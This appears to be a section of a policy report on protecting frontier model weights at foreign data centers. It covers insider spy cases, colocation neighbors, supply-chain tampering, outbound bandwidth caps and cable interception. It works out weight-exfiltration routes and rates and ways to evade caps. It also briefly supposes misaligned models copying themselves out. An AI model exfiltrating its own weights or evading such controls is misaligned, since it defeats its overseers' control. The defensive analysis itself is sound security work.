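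Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* recounts trial evidence that a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000. After the meeting, he received two $100,000 payments through a Lebanese bank account in his father's name. The watch and payments together come to about a quarter of the budget that Nevo and colleagues allow for one operation by a crime syndicate.

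FBI agents first questioned Abouammo in October 2018, more than three years after he had left Twitter. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he left prison in June 2025. The US Supreme Court later threw out one count, for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried it in the wrong state (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling left in place his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

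Alzabarah never stood trial. According to the complaint, he flew out of the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, resigned by email on the way, and soon had a job in Saudi Arabia through which he kept working for the kingdom. An insider at a Gulf site who stole for the host government wouldn't need to flee, because the only government that could arrest them there would be the one that had asked for the theft.

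The Twitter case also bears on the SL5 draft's controls:

- **Two-person rules** assume that two people won't go bad together. If one technician in fifty were secretly working for someone else, and each had turned independently, a random pair would both be compromised about once in 2,500 times. Saudi officials allegedly recruited two people at one company within about six months. A host government that can pressure every resident could do the same more easily, so a sensible pair would be one local technician and one person from the home state.
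- **Regular rechecks** can miss a short operation. The whole recruitment took less time than the 13 months between checks at SenL-5.
- **Disclosure rules** depend on honesty. Twitter already required staff to report gifts and conflicts of interest, and Abouammo didn't.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, involved no proven link to a government. He joined the company in May 2019 and, prosecutors said, began stealing three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the material as thousands of pages about the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models. A check at hiring would not have found the offer, because it came later.

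A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

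Each trade secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that Ding was sentenced to one year less a day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported that the State Department's October sanctions covered five Chinese entities, including Ding's company. Sanctions are one of the few penalties the United States can impose without another country's help, but they probably frighten a company with foreign customers more than they would a technician.

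Some insiders have no foreign connection. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported xAI's allegation that he had admitted in writing to taking secrets and trying to hide what he had done. He had sold about $7 million of xAI shares three days before quitting. xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly encouraging former xAI staff to steal, and lost twice. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported the judge's ruling that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

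These cases partly support the operator view. All four people worked for American companies, and the FBI could easily reach the two whom the Saudi government recruited. But none was a data center technician or is known to have taken weights. A developer that builds abroad still risks having an insider like Ding at headquarters, and it also gives several hundred more people physical access to its machines.

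The cases also come from a country where companies go to court and prosecutors publish what they find. If a technician in Abu Dhabi copied something for the Emirati government, there would probably be no trial or press release. The lack of well-known insider cases at Gulf data centers is therefore weak evidence that the sites are safe.

### Who rents the next rack

In colocation, other tenants' staff can also enter the building. Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity, according to Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman, a law student who worked on AI for the federal government. The share of capacity is more useful here because a count of data centers gives a small server room as much weight as a large campus.

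Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models inches from a Chinese tenant bound by China's intelligence laws. They don't give an example, and training clusters for frontier models tend to fill whole buildings. Serving a model takes much less space. A model the size of *Kimi K3* needs about nine accelerators, which take up only part of a rack. A developer that wants to give customers in Singapore fast answers could easily end up with a full copy of its weights in a shared hall.

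A spy who works for a tenant has a badge and an ordinary reason to be in the data center, and doesn't need the host's help. The tenant could also leave a receiver running in its own rack for years, although picking up signals from chips at a distance isn't yet practical. Shah and Feldman add that flaws in virtualization software, accelerators and cooling systems sometimes let one tenant see into another's environment. A developer can avoid many of these flaws by renting whole machines that no other customer uses, though it may still share the cooling system.

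Developers may not know who their neighbors are. Shah and Feldman say that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are, and that vacancies have been near zero for three years, so tenants take whatever space they can get. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on new facilities in Southeast Asia, where American companies are also looking for space, so Chinese and American developers in Malaysia, for example, may be neighbors without knowing it.

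Shah and Feldman write that tampering is much easier overseas because oversight is weaker there. They offer no figures, but their opening example supports the claim. In 2024, American officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. Those officials have no power to remove a tenant in Kuala Lumpur, and the host government may welcome the rent.

A developer can reduce the risk from neighboring tenants by renting a whole building, or a separate hall with its own entrance, guards and repair staff. The lease can also require the landlord to name the other tenants and give notice of new ones. These measures cost more in a tight market, and the landlord's list might not reveal a Chinese company that rents through a reseller. An American rule of January 2025 would have required developers to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but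 Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. Even if a developer rents a whole building, the landlord's electricians and guards remain a risk.

### Keeping people away from the machines

Developers can also run a foreign site with very few people in it. Administrators log in from the home state, and nobody on site has an account that can reach the weights. Technicians replace numbered parts from work orders without knowing what the machines are running. Because the people who can touch the hardware are separate from the people who can give it instructions, a thief would need someone from each group, or a device that can issue the instructions. However, remote administration relies on a connection that attackers can try to break into from anywhere.

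Opening the halls less often also helps. If half a percent of the servers fail each month and the developer leaves them switched off until a vetted team visits every three months, less than 1 percent of the capacity would be idle on average. That is a small loss for a site that answers users' questions. Infrequent repairs are harder to accept for training, because a large run uses thousands of accelerators together and a failure can interrupt all of them. If the halls stay locked between visits, any other entry is suspicious, which makes the alarms much more useful. A traveling team of 20 could also consist entirely of people with home-state clearances whose families live in the home state.

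AI agents could also reduce the number of administrators, but they bring their own risk, which is about the same in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider, since they might copy themselves out. They expect most defenses against spies to work against these models too, but the first version of the standard has no measures designed for them.

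A locked, remotely run site abroad might be almost as secure as a domestic one against criminals and third-country spies. The host government is harder to keep out, because someone still has to guard the doors between visits, and the government can pressure guards who live in the country. The developer can send the camera footage directly to its own staff in the home state, so that people the host can't pressure can see if a guard lets someone in. The host could cut the connection, and the developer should treat that like an unexplained power cut.

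## Foreign-built facilities and network equipment

Locked halls and remote administrators don't protect against a device installed before the AI developer arrived. At a foreign site, a local company probably chose the switches, cooling controllers and concrete supplier, often before the developer signed a lease, and some of that company's suppliers may be Chinese.

A thief who relies on equipment to steal model weights needs both a foothold, meaning a device inside the site that the thief controls, and a way to get a file of one or two terabytes out. A hacked cooling pump can't read the weights, and a hidden radio is useless unless the thief can get the weights to it.

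### Footholds

Some equipment is much closer to the weights than the rest:

- Switches and routers carry the traffic between machines. Whoever controls one can copy that traffic, which is worthless without the keys if the machines encrypt it, and may be able to reach machines that a firewall should protect.
- Management controllers are small computers on each server's motherboard that let administrators restart and repair the server remotely. They run independently of the server's operating system and can install new firmware, as Guo and Tomlinson explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST. Malicious firmware can survive a fresh operating system and even new disks.
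- Power and cooling controllers normally have their own network. They become dangerous when someone connects it to the servers' network, for instance to share temperature readings. In 2013 criminals entered the American retailer Target's network with a refrigeration contractor's login and stole about 40 million card numbers.
- The building can contain cables, antennas or microphones that someone hid there during construction.

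Management controllers are the most worrying of these, because an intruder can use them to spread across a whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends giving the management network the strictest protection. It also points out that so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little power to demand changes. Both problems are the same whether the data center is in Ohio or Abu Dhabi.

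Attestation should catch altered firmware on the processor and the accelerators, but it does not cover the switches, the management controller, the cooling system or the walls. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft also leaves the building, its power and cooling, and full coverage of the supply chain to other work. The draft therefore offers the least help with the parts that a foreign landlord usually supplies.

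### Getting two terabytes out

IAPS distinguishes three ways data can leave a data center. The main network, which carries answers to users, is the fastest, and defenders usually watch it most closely. The management network is separate, and some sites give it its own outside connection so that administrators can log in when the main network fails. The third is a covert channel, such as a hidden radio.

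In May 2025 Reuters reported that American energy officials had found undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. China's embassy in Washington called the suggestion a smear, and nobody has shown that anyone used the radios. But data centers contain many batteries and power electronics, and a radio hidden in this equipment would bypass the firewalls. Shielded walls would block the signals from most such radios, and a survey with a radio receiver would find many of them.

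The table shows how long it would take to send out an illustrative 2-terabyte model, slightly larger than *Kimi K3*. In the last column, the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size.

| Outbound speed | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (500 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 19 months |

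At the top speed, the theft is finished before anyone can respond. At the lower speeds, the outcome depends on how well the site detects theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the same small chance of catching the thief each day. If that chance is 1 percent, a thief who needs 23 days succeeds about four times in five, and one who needs six years almost never does. If it is 0.1 percent, the paper's figure, the six-year thief still succeeds about one time in ten, and the 19-month thief more than half the time. By then, though, the stolen model would be badly out of date.

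An encryption key is so short that it can cross even a very slow covert channel in seconds. If an accomplice can copy the encrypted drives, the thief only has to transmit the key wirelessly. The low bandwidth of covert channels therefore protects weights much better against a foreign hacker than against a host government, which can send someone in to copy the drives.

### Outbound bandwidth caps

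An outbound bandwidth cap is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, and it works no matter what software a thief has compromised. Thiergart and colleagues want the SL5 standard to require one, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the attack. They don't specify a speed; each developer would choose one at which stealing its model would take unacceptably long. In May 2025, Anthropic included bandwidth controls among the measures it announced for protecting weights against non-state attackers.

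Capping outbound traffic depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues write that a developer needs other controls where this isn't true. The condition is hardest to meet at a site that serves a popular model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap that allowed that much traffic, about 12 megabytes per second, would let a thief who took over the whole connection remove a 1-terabyte model in one day and a 2-terabyte model in two. One commenter on the post put both the model and each data center's daily text at 1 to 10 terabytes, which doesn't improve the ratio.

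A thief couldn't use the site's whole connection, because customers would stop getting answers. The thief would have to use the spare capacity kept for busy hours or hide data inside genuine answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a scheme that counters the second method by checking that each answer is one the model would have produced.

Developers can tighten a cap by compressing the text before it leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts the same small, unimportant model on both sides of the boundary, so the site sends only the information that the small model can't predict. With small models tuned to different topics, the method shrank ordinary chat text to about 9 percent of its size without losing a word. A site that sends out a terabyte of text a day would then need a cap of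 only about 1 megabyte per second, the middle row of the table. At that rate, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take about three weeks.

Other methods tested change the text. Asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly reduced math and coding answers to about 3 percent of their original size. In the most extreme version, a small model outside the site asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits leave the site per answer. On harder tests, the small model then solved 7 to 38 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and the large model had got right. That is too unreliable for a product, but it could suit a very dangerous model with few users.

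Images and video weaken caps much more than text does. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes, one image 1.5 megabytes, and half an hour of video more than a gigabyte. A developer that sells video can keep its cap low by running the video model outside the enclave, so that only text instructions cross the boundary.

Thieves can compress weights too. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to about 1.15, and after some retraining it scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5 percent. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 2.26 bits and retrained much less, fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models might be compressed by a factor of 100 or more, but for those they measured only how close the compressed weights came to the originals,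 not whether the models still worked.

These figures overstate the danger for many frontier models, because developers often already compress weights to make them cheaper to run. Compressing a file like *Kimi K3*'s to 1.15 bits per parameter would make it about four times smaller, rather than fourteen. Keeping an uncompressed copy at the site gives a thief only a larger file to choose from, since either copy would compress to about the same size.

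Caps on outbound data also rely on the assumption that part of a model is worth very little. That is reasonable when every layer depends on the others, but not when a developer adds a small file of private adjustments, called an adapter, to an open model. Adapters are often between 10 and 200 megabytes, and at 10 kilobytes per second, a 100-megabyte adapter could be copied out in under three hours. A cap would therefore give almost no protection to a European company that customizes a Chinese open model on a foreign-owned campus, or to research methods, which are even smaller.

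Upload limits also need protection against tampering. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, describes a building with a single entrance that every cable passes through. Splitters on the outgoing fiber feed several separate monitors that count the data. Some of the monitors would come from unusual manufacturing processes, so that one supplier's hidden flaw couldn't disable them all, and each would show its count on an attached screen instead of sending it over a network.

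This design suits a foreign site quite well because a device that only counts and limits data can be simple enough for a developer to build itself and bring in. Greenblatt, who isn't a security expert, gave it about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves couldn't extract the weights without defeating the site's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance of being a useful line of defense. But a host government can often defeat physical security. Its technicians could run a faster cable around the device or leave with a drive. A cap abroad therefore protects well against China hacking in through a switch, but much less well against the host country.

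If weights leaked, a developer with several foreign sites would want to know which site they came from. Brown and colleagues hid a mark in one layer of a model to record where and when the copy was made. The mark survived light retraining, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. To read the mark, the developer would also need to examine the stolen copy, which a government thief would probably keep secret.

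### Who built the building

A developer that builds a data center at home can choose its contractors, watch them work and reject suspicious deliveries. Abroad, the host country may require local contractors, and a developer that leases a facility usually arrives after the structure is built.

The United States had this problem with its embassy in Moscow. Under an agreement with the Soviet Union, Soviet workers began building a new embassy in 1979, using concrete parts cast elsewhere without American supervision. In 1985 the Americans stopped work after finding listening devices inside the structure. They eventually removed the top two floors and built four new ones with American workers and materials, and the building opened in 2000. In 1987 the Soviet Union responded by displaying devices it said were found in its own buildings in the United States. In 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American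 ambassador plans of the bugs in the Moscow building, confirming that they were real.

In 1984 the NSA found bugs in 16 electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The typewriters were American-made, and the Soviets had probably planted the bugs while the machines were held in customs. Servers shipped to a data center abroad also have to pass through the host country's customs, and a company can't send them by diplomatic pouch as a government can.

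These cases show that a host can hide devices in a building and in imported equipment for years. They are weaker evidence about the theft of model weights, because the Soviets wanted conversations and typed letters, which microphones and simple sensors can pick up. To steal weights, a bug in a data center wall would have to read a running chip from a distance, which is still far from practical. A builder who wanted weights would do better to hide a cable that bypasses the cap, or to plan a way into the hall that the alarms don't cover.

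The African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa is a closer parallel, because the alleged theft involved a computer network. China funded and built the headquarters, and Huawei supplied equipment for its data center. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the building's servers had copied their contents to Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years, until technicians noticed in 2017. China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd, the chair of the organization's commission called the allegations false, and Huawei said any leak had not come from its equipment. In 2020 Reuters described an internal memo about a separate breach, in which suspected Chinese hackers took footage from the headquarters' security cameras.

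If *Le Monde* was right, the thieves had more than enough time to copy a model's weights. Two hours a night at 100 megabits per second, a modest speed for an office, moves 90 gigabytes, so copying a 2-terabyte model would take about three weeks. A bandwidth cap could have slowed the transfers, and anyone reading the nightly traffic figures could have noticed them. An AI company would probably have both protections, but it would need to make sure that the landlord wasn't responsible for monitoring the traffic.

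### The host's telecom networks

Huawei has sold 5G equipment to carriers in many countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. A data center in any of these countries may depend on carriers that use Chinese equipment, even if it has none on site. G42 says its buildings no longer contain Chinese equipment. Suppliers often have remote access to their equipment for maintenance, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to support the state's intelligence work.

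A compromised carrier wouldn't see the weights, because developers encrypt their traffic. (The next section covers the risk to files moving between sites.) But it could help a thief who already had access to the developer's network. The thief could address the stolen data to an ordinary customer, and the carrier's equipment could copy it on the way. Monitoring only for suspicious destinations would miss this, but a cap on total outbound traffic would still limit how much could be stolen. The developer should therefore enforce the cap inside its own data halls rather than rely on the carrier.

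Inspection can reduce the risk from a supplier, but only to a limited extent. From 2010, Huawei funded a center in England that examined its equipment and source code under British government oversight. In 2019, the center's oversight board could give only limited assurance about the risk to British networks because Huawei's software was so poorly engineered. British officials didn't think the Chinese state had caused the flaws. In 2020, Britain told carriers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Few AI developers renting a data hall in Malaysia could inspect equipment more thoroughly than the center did.

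Excluding Chinese equipment from a network doesn't stop Chinese intelligence from breaking into it. By the end of 2024, American officials had found that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into nine American telecom companies. The group reached call records and the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, and often got in through known flaws in routers made by American companies. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had hit organizations in 80 countries. China denies involvement. In February 2026 Singapore's government said that another group, which security researchers link to China, had targeted all four of the country's main telecom companies and taken a small amount of technical data.

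These intrusions weaken the argument that Huawei makes foreign networks uniquely dangerous, since an American carrier without any Huawei equipment was also breached. A supplier still has an easier job than a hacker, because it doesn't need to find a flaw and doesn't lose access when the carrier installs an update.

Chinese developers have similar reasons to worry about American equipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed NSA staff opening shipments of American-made network equipment and adding surveillance devices before sending the equipment on to foreign customers. Cisco, whose boxes appeared in photographs of this work, complained to President Obama. A Chinese company that rents a data hall in Malaysia full of American switches could reasonably want to inspect them.

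The Moscow bugs and the intercepted routers are strong evidence that states can compromise buildings and equipment, and the telecom intrusions show that states still get into well-defended networks. There is no public evidence that any state has used such access to steal model weights, but a theft through a supplier's equipment would be among the least likely to become public.

### Chinese parts in American data centers

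American sites also contain Chinese equipment. IAPS warns that Western AI data centers depend on some components made in China, and recommends that governments identify them and move production elsewhere. Chinese companies are major suppliers of batteries and of the optical modules that connect AI servers. The most advanced accelerators come mostly from Taiwan, for data centers in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, so moving a data center would not protect it from chips that were tampered with at the factory.

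The US government can restrict such parts at home but has held back. Shah and Feldman write that the Commerce Department drafted a rule against selling Chinese equipment for American data centers. The Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing China after a dispute over rare earth minerals.

If G42's buildings are free of Huawei equipment, a Microsoft data hall in Abu Dhabi may have less Chinese equipment than a similar one in Virginia. Nobody has published an inventory of either, so there is no evidence that foreign sites are full of compromised hardware or that they have less of it than American sites.

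Public evidence of tampering with servers is also thin. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

The clearest difference between domestic and foreign sites is the developer's right to inspect the building and equipment. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and to examine critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and regularly afterward. They want the same requirements to apply to subcontractors. A developer that owns its site can do these inspections whenever it likes. One that rents space abroad may own the servers but not the switches, cooling controllers or walls, and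 it needs the landlord's permission to open those.

The developer can ask for those rights in the lease, along with a list of every supplier and permission to have its own people present during construction. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the landlord still needs a tenant. After the accelerators arrive, moving out would cost far more than accepting the landlord's refusal.

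## Model checkpoints on international links and submarine cables

The weights in a foreign data center often arrive over cables that run under foreign streets, through telecom companies' buildings and along the seabed. A landlord can let a developer open every cabinet in a rented hall, but nobody can offer the developer similar access to the cables outside.

### What crosses the border

A developer that serves a model abroad sends each site a copy of the finished weights, and another whenever it updates the model. A developer that trains abroad also has reason to send checkpoints home as backups. These checkpoints are much bigger than the finished model because resuming training usually requires the weights at high precision plus two more numbers per weight, which record how that weight has been changing. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per weight, compared with a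 little over half a byte in the download of *Kimi K3*.

Splitting one training run between sites produces the most traffic. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to resynchronize the copies. An uncompressed update contains a number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model.

The table shows rough volumes for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of *Kimi K3*. The schedules are assumptions, not any company's figures.

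| Traffic | One transfer | Assumed schedule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model to five foreign sites | 1.56 terabytes per site | Monthly | 94 terabytes a year |
| Full checkpoints sent home | 34 terabytes | Daily for 90 days | 3,000 terabytes |
| Updates between two training sites | 5.6 terabytes each way | Hourly for 90 days | 12,000 terabytes each way |

Even the traffic in the last row averages only about 12 gigabits per second in each direction, and a modern submarine cable can carry hundreds of terabits per second. But machines within one building usually exchange updates at every training step, and doing that across an ocean would take far more capacity.

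A thief who wants the finished model needs only one of the monthly deliveries. Training updates are less useful because each one only lists changes to the weights. But someone with one full checkpoint, every later update and the training recipe could work out the current weights.

### Where someone can tap a link

A file sent from Abu Dhabi to Virginia starts on a local carrier's fiber and reaches a landing station, the building where a submarine cable comes ashore. It may come ashore several more times on the way, since most cables between Asia and Europe cross Egypt overland. Each country on the route has some power over the part of the route in its territory. A file sent from Texas to Virginia normally stays in the United States.

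Landing stations are the easiest places to tap a submarine cable because the equipment there already handles the signal and the host government can order the operator to help. In 2008, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, began testing Tempora, a system that stored traffic from fiber-optic cables. Its taps were in Britain and at a British base in Cyprus, and companies that owned the cables or landing stations knew about them.

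On land, a spy can also open a manhole and bend a fiber slightly so that a little light escapes into a detector. The operator may notice the lost light if it measures carefully.

Submarine cables have repeaters every 50 to 100 kilometers to boost the signal. Anyone who can get inside a repeater can reach the fibers, which is much easier for the manufacturer or a repair crew than for a diver. American officials have steered several cable projects away from HMN Technologies, a Chinese cable builder in which Huawei once held a stake, partly because they feared spying.

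The best-known undersea tap dates from the 1970s, when American divers attached a recorder to a Soviet navy cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. Submarines returned regularly to collect the tapes until an NSA employee sold the secret to the Soviet Union. That cable was copper, and the divers could pick up its signals without cutting into it. A tap on a modern cable would have to get past a high-voltage power line to reach the fibers, then store or send away an enormous amount of data. The United States reportedly has a submarine that can do this, but there is no public proof that it has done so.

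### The taps on Google's private links

In October 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA and GCHQ were copying entire data flows between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's, according to The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a reprint of a Washington Post story. The agencies processed more than 181 million records in one 30-day period. Both companies had bought or leased fiber for their own use and believed that this kept their data safe.

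The program, MUSCULAR, got access outside the United States through a telecom operator that the documents didn't name. GCHQ put everything into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic, and the NSA's software then unpacked the companies' internal formats and selected the data the agency wanted.

Google had guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks at its data centers, but the agencies didn't need to enter them. Google encrypted users' traffic on the public internet but decrypted it at the edge of its own network. A hand-drawn sketch in an NSA presentation labeled that point "added and removed here!", referring to the encryption.

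The NSA tapped links abroad partly for legal reasons. The Tico Times reported that collection on this scale would have been illegal inside the United States, but that overseas the NSA could presume anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. An American developer that sends checkpoints between foreign sites therefore has less legal protection from its own government than one that keeps them at home. A Chinese developer that sends checkpoints home from Malaysia has no legal protection from the NSA.

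Google had announced a month before the story that it was racing to encrypt these links. Yahoo and Microsoft announced similar plans within weeks after it. According to Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit*, Google now encrypts traffic within and between its data centers. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* describes encryption in the network hardware for Azure traffic that leaves Microsoft's control as it travels between data centers.

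A developer that rents capacity still has to check which links the cloud provider encrypts. Google Cloud leaves customers to encrypt connections that use external internet addresses, and its description of default encryption excludes links between a customer's own data centers and Google's. Microsoft says it doesn't currently encrypt traffic on one common type of private connection to Azure, though customers can add encryption. A developer that assumed its traffic was safe from interception because the line was private would repeat the mistake Google made before 2013.

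### Cut cables

Cutting a cable stops traffic but doesn't give anyone a copy of it. Worldwide, 150 to 200 cable faults occur each year, mostly because anchors and fishing gear hit the cables. When several cables failed in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft warned customers of delays on traffic through the Middle East.

A cable cut can still help a thief indirectly. Traffic moves to other routes, perhaps through a country that is better at tapping cables, and a repair ship has a legitimate reason to open the cable. The site's engineers may also turn on an unencrypted backup connection. These risks are small if the developer encrypts the weights before they leave the building.

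### What an eavesdropper gets

Someone who taps a well-encrypted transfer gets the scrambled file (ciphertext), its size and the time of the transfer. Google's default cipher, AES-128, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys a second would need about ten million years to try them all.

The size and timing of transfers reveal some information. A sudden transfer of 1.5 terabytes to Abu Dhabi suggests a new model is coming and gives a rough idea of its size. Hourly bursts between two countries suggest a shared training run. A developer can hide these patterns by sending a constant stream of filler data.

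To get the weights themselves, the thief needs a way around the cipher:

- **The keys.** Modern protocols create a fresh key for each session and delete it afterward, so a key stolen next month won't open last month's traffic. But if the developer locks the weight file with its own key before sending it, and keeps using that key, a thief who recorded the file can open it whenever the key leaks. Each delivery should have its own file key.
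- **A flawed encryptor.** For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments, including Saudi Arabia's. In 2015 the American company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls that could let someone decrypt the connections they protected.
- **A compromised endpoint.** If decryption happens in a router near the entrance, the weights cross the rest of the building in readable form. Keeping the file encrypted all the way to the accelerators closes this gap, as far as the accelerators themselves can be trusted.

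The host government gains little from tapping the cable, since it can already reach the building where the file ends up. Tapping mostly helps third countries, and if the file is well encrypted, they would still need the same keys or software flaws that they would need to attack a site in Texas. For finished models, this supports the operator view's premise that remote attackers can reach weights about equally well in any country.

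### Recording now and decrypting later

An eavesdropper can also store the ciphertext in case they can decrypt it later. The 12,000 terabytes sent in one direction during the hypothetical training run would fit on about 400 large hard drives, which any intelligence service can afford.

The weak point is how the two ends agree on a key. Each computer picks a secret number, puts it through a calculation that today's computers can do easily but practically cannot reverse, and sends the result. Each then combines its own secret number with the result it received, and both arrive at the same key. The usual version relies on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could reverse the calculation, recover the key from a recording of the exchange, and decrypt everything that followed. Ciphers such as AES would be much harder for it to break.

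Post-quantum key exchange relies on a different math problem. In ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024, one computer sends a public key built from a large set of equations with small random errors added. The other uses that key to encrypt a random secret, which only the first computer can recover with its private key. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve such equations, even with a quantum computer. Google's internal protocol combines ML-KEM with elliptic curves, so an eavesdropper would have to break both.

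According to *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026), researchers thought in 2012 that breaking a standard RSA key would take a quantum computer with a billion qubits, its basic units. By 2025 Google's estimate was under a million qubits, running for less than a week. The best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits. In a 2026 survey of experts, the average odds of a capable machine within ten years were between 28 and 49 percent. Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which sells connections with post-quantum encryption, but the figures come from other sources.

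A frontier model usually loses most of its commercial value within a year or two, as better ones replace it. If the survey's odds were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of such a machine within two years would be 6 to 10 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the machine is more likely to arrive later in the decade. A thief who decrypted a 2027 model in 2035 would probably find that anyone could download a better one.

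This reasoning fails for some models. A government might have trained one on military secrets that stay sensitive for decades. Weights can reveal training methods that developers still use, and an old model could help an attacker find weaknesses in a weapon or a bank that still runs it. Old weights would also keep their value if governments agreed to limit new training runs.

Decryption might also come sooner, and without a quantum computer. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that on December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of America's most sensitive systems to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately, after AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption in use today. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat. But a mathematical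 shortcut could be found suddenly, within the life of a model that a developer is sending today, whereas rivals can watch a quantum computer being built over several years.

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that lowered the company's long-term confidence in the mathematics behind the replacement standards. Membrey notes that the attack in that research beats existing attacks only on versions far larger than anyone uses. Combining old and new cryptography, as Google does, is a sensible response to doubts about either.

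Some links a developer might use don't have this protection yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* reports that Google Cloud aims to remove the store-now-decrypt-later risk by the end of 2027. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the services due to get this protection by then include Cloud VPN, Cloud Interconnect and Storage Transfer Service, which a customer might use to move a weight file between sites.

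A developer doesn't have to wait, because it controls both ends of the link. It can hand-carry a short secret key to the foreign site once and mix it into every later key exchange. An eavesdropper who broke the key exchange would then still need that secret key.

### The SL5 draft's rules for links

Thiergart and colleagues allow an SL5 network to cover several buildings, including remote offices and other data centers, if every building meets all the SL5 requirements. Each connection between buildings needs at least two encryptors in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The idea comes from the NSA, whose *Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package* (2018) describes how to send classified data across an untrusted network inside multiple encrypted tunnels.

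The encryptors must also pass Level 3 of the American government's standard for encryption modules, which requires protection against physical tampering. Google's general-purpose encryption is validated at Level 1, which does not require it. This matters most in a building that a host's technicians can enter. Governments and their contractors can buy stronger encryptors certified by the NSA, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that these may be preferable if the government cooperates.

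Weight enclaves have stricter rules. Each must be inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. To move more data out of an enclave than its bandwidth cap allows, a developer must use encrypted physical media, such as hand-carried drives.

This rule makes sense even if the encryption is perfect, because a thief inside the network could send weights over any connection fast enough for the developer to send them. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, sending one copy of the finished model would take 18 days, one training update 65 days, and one full checkpoint more than a year. A developer that raised the cap to make these transfers practical would lose most of the protection the cap provides.

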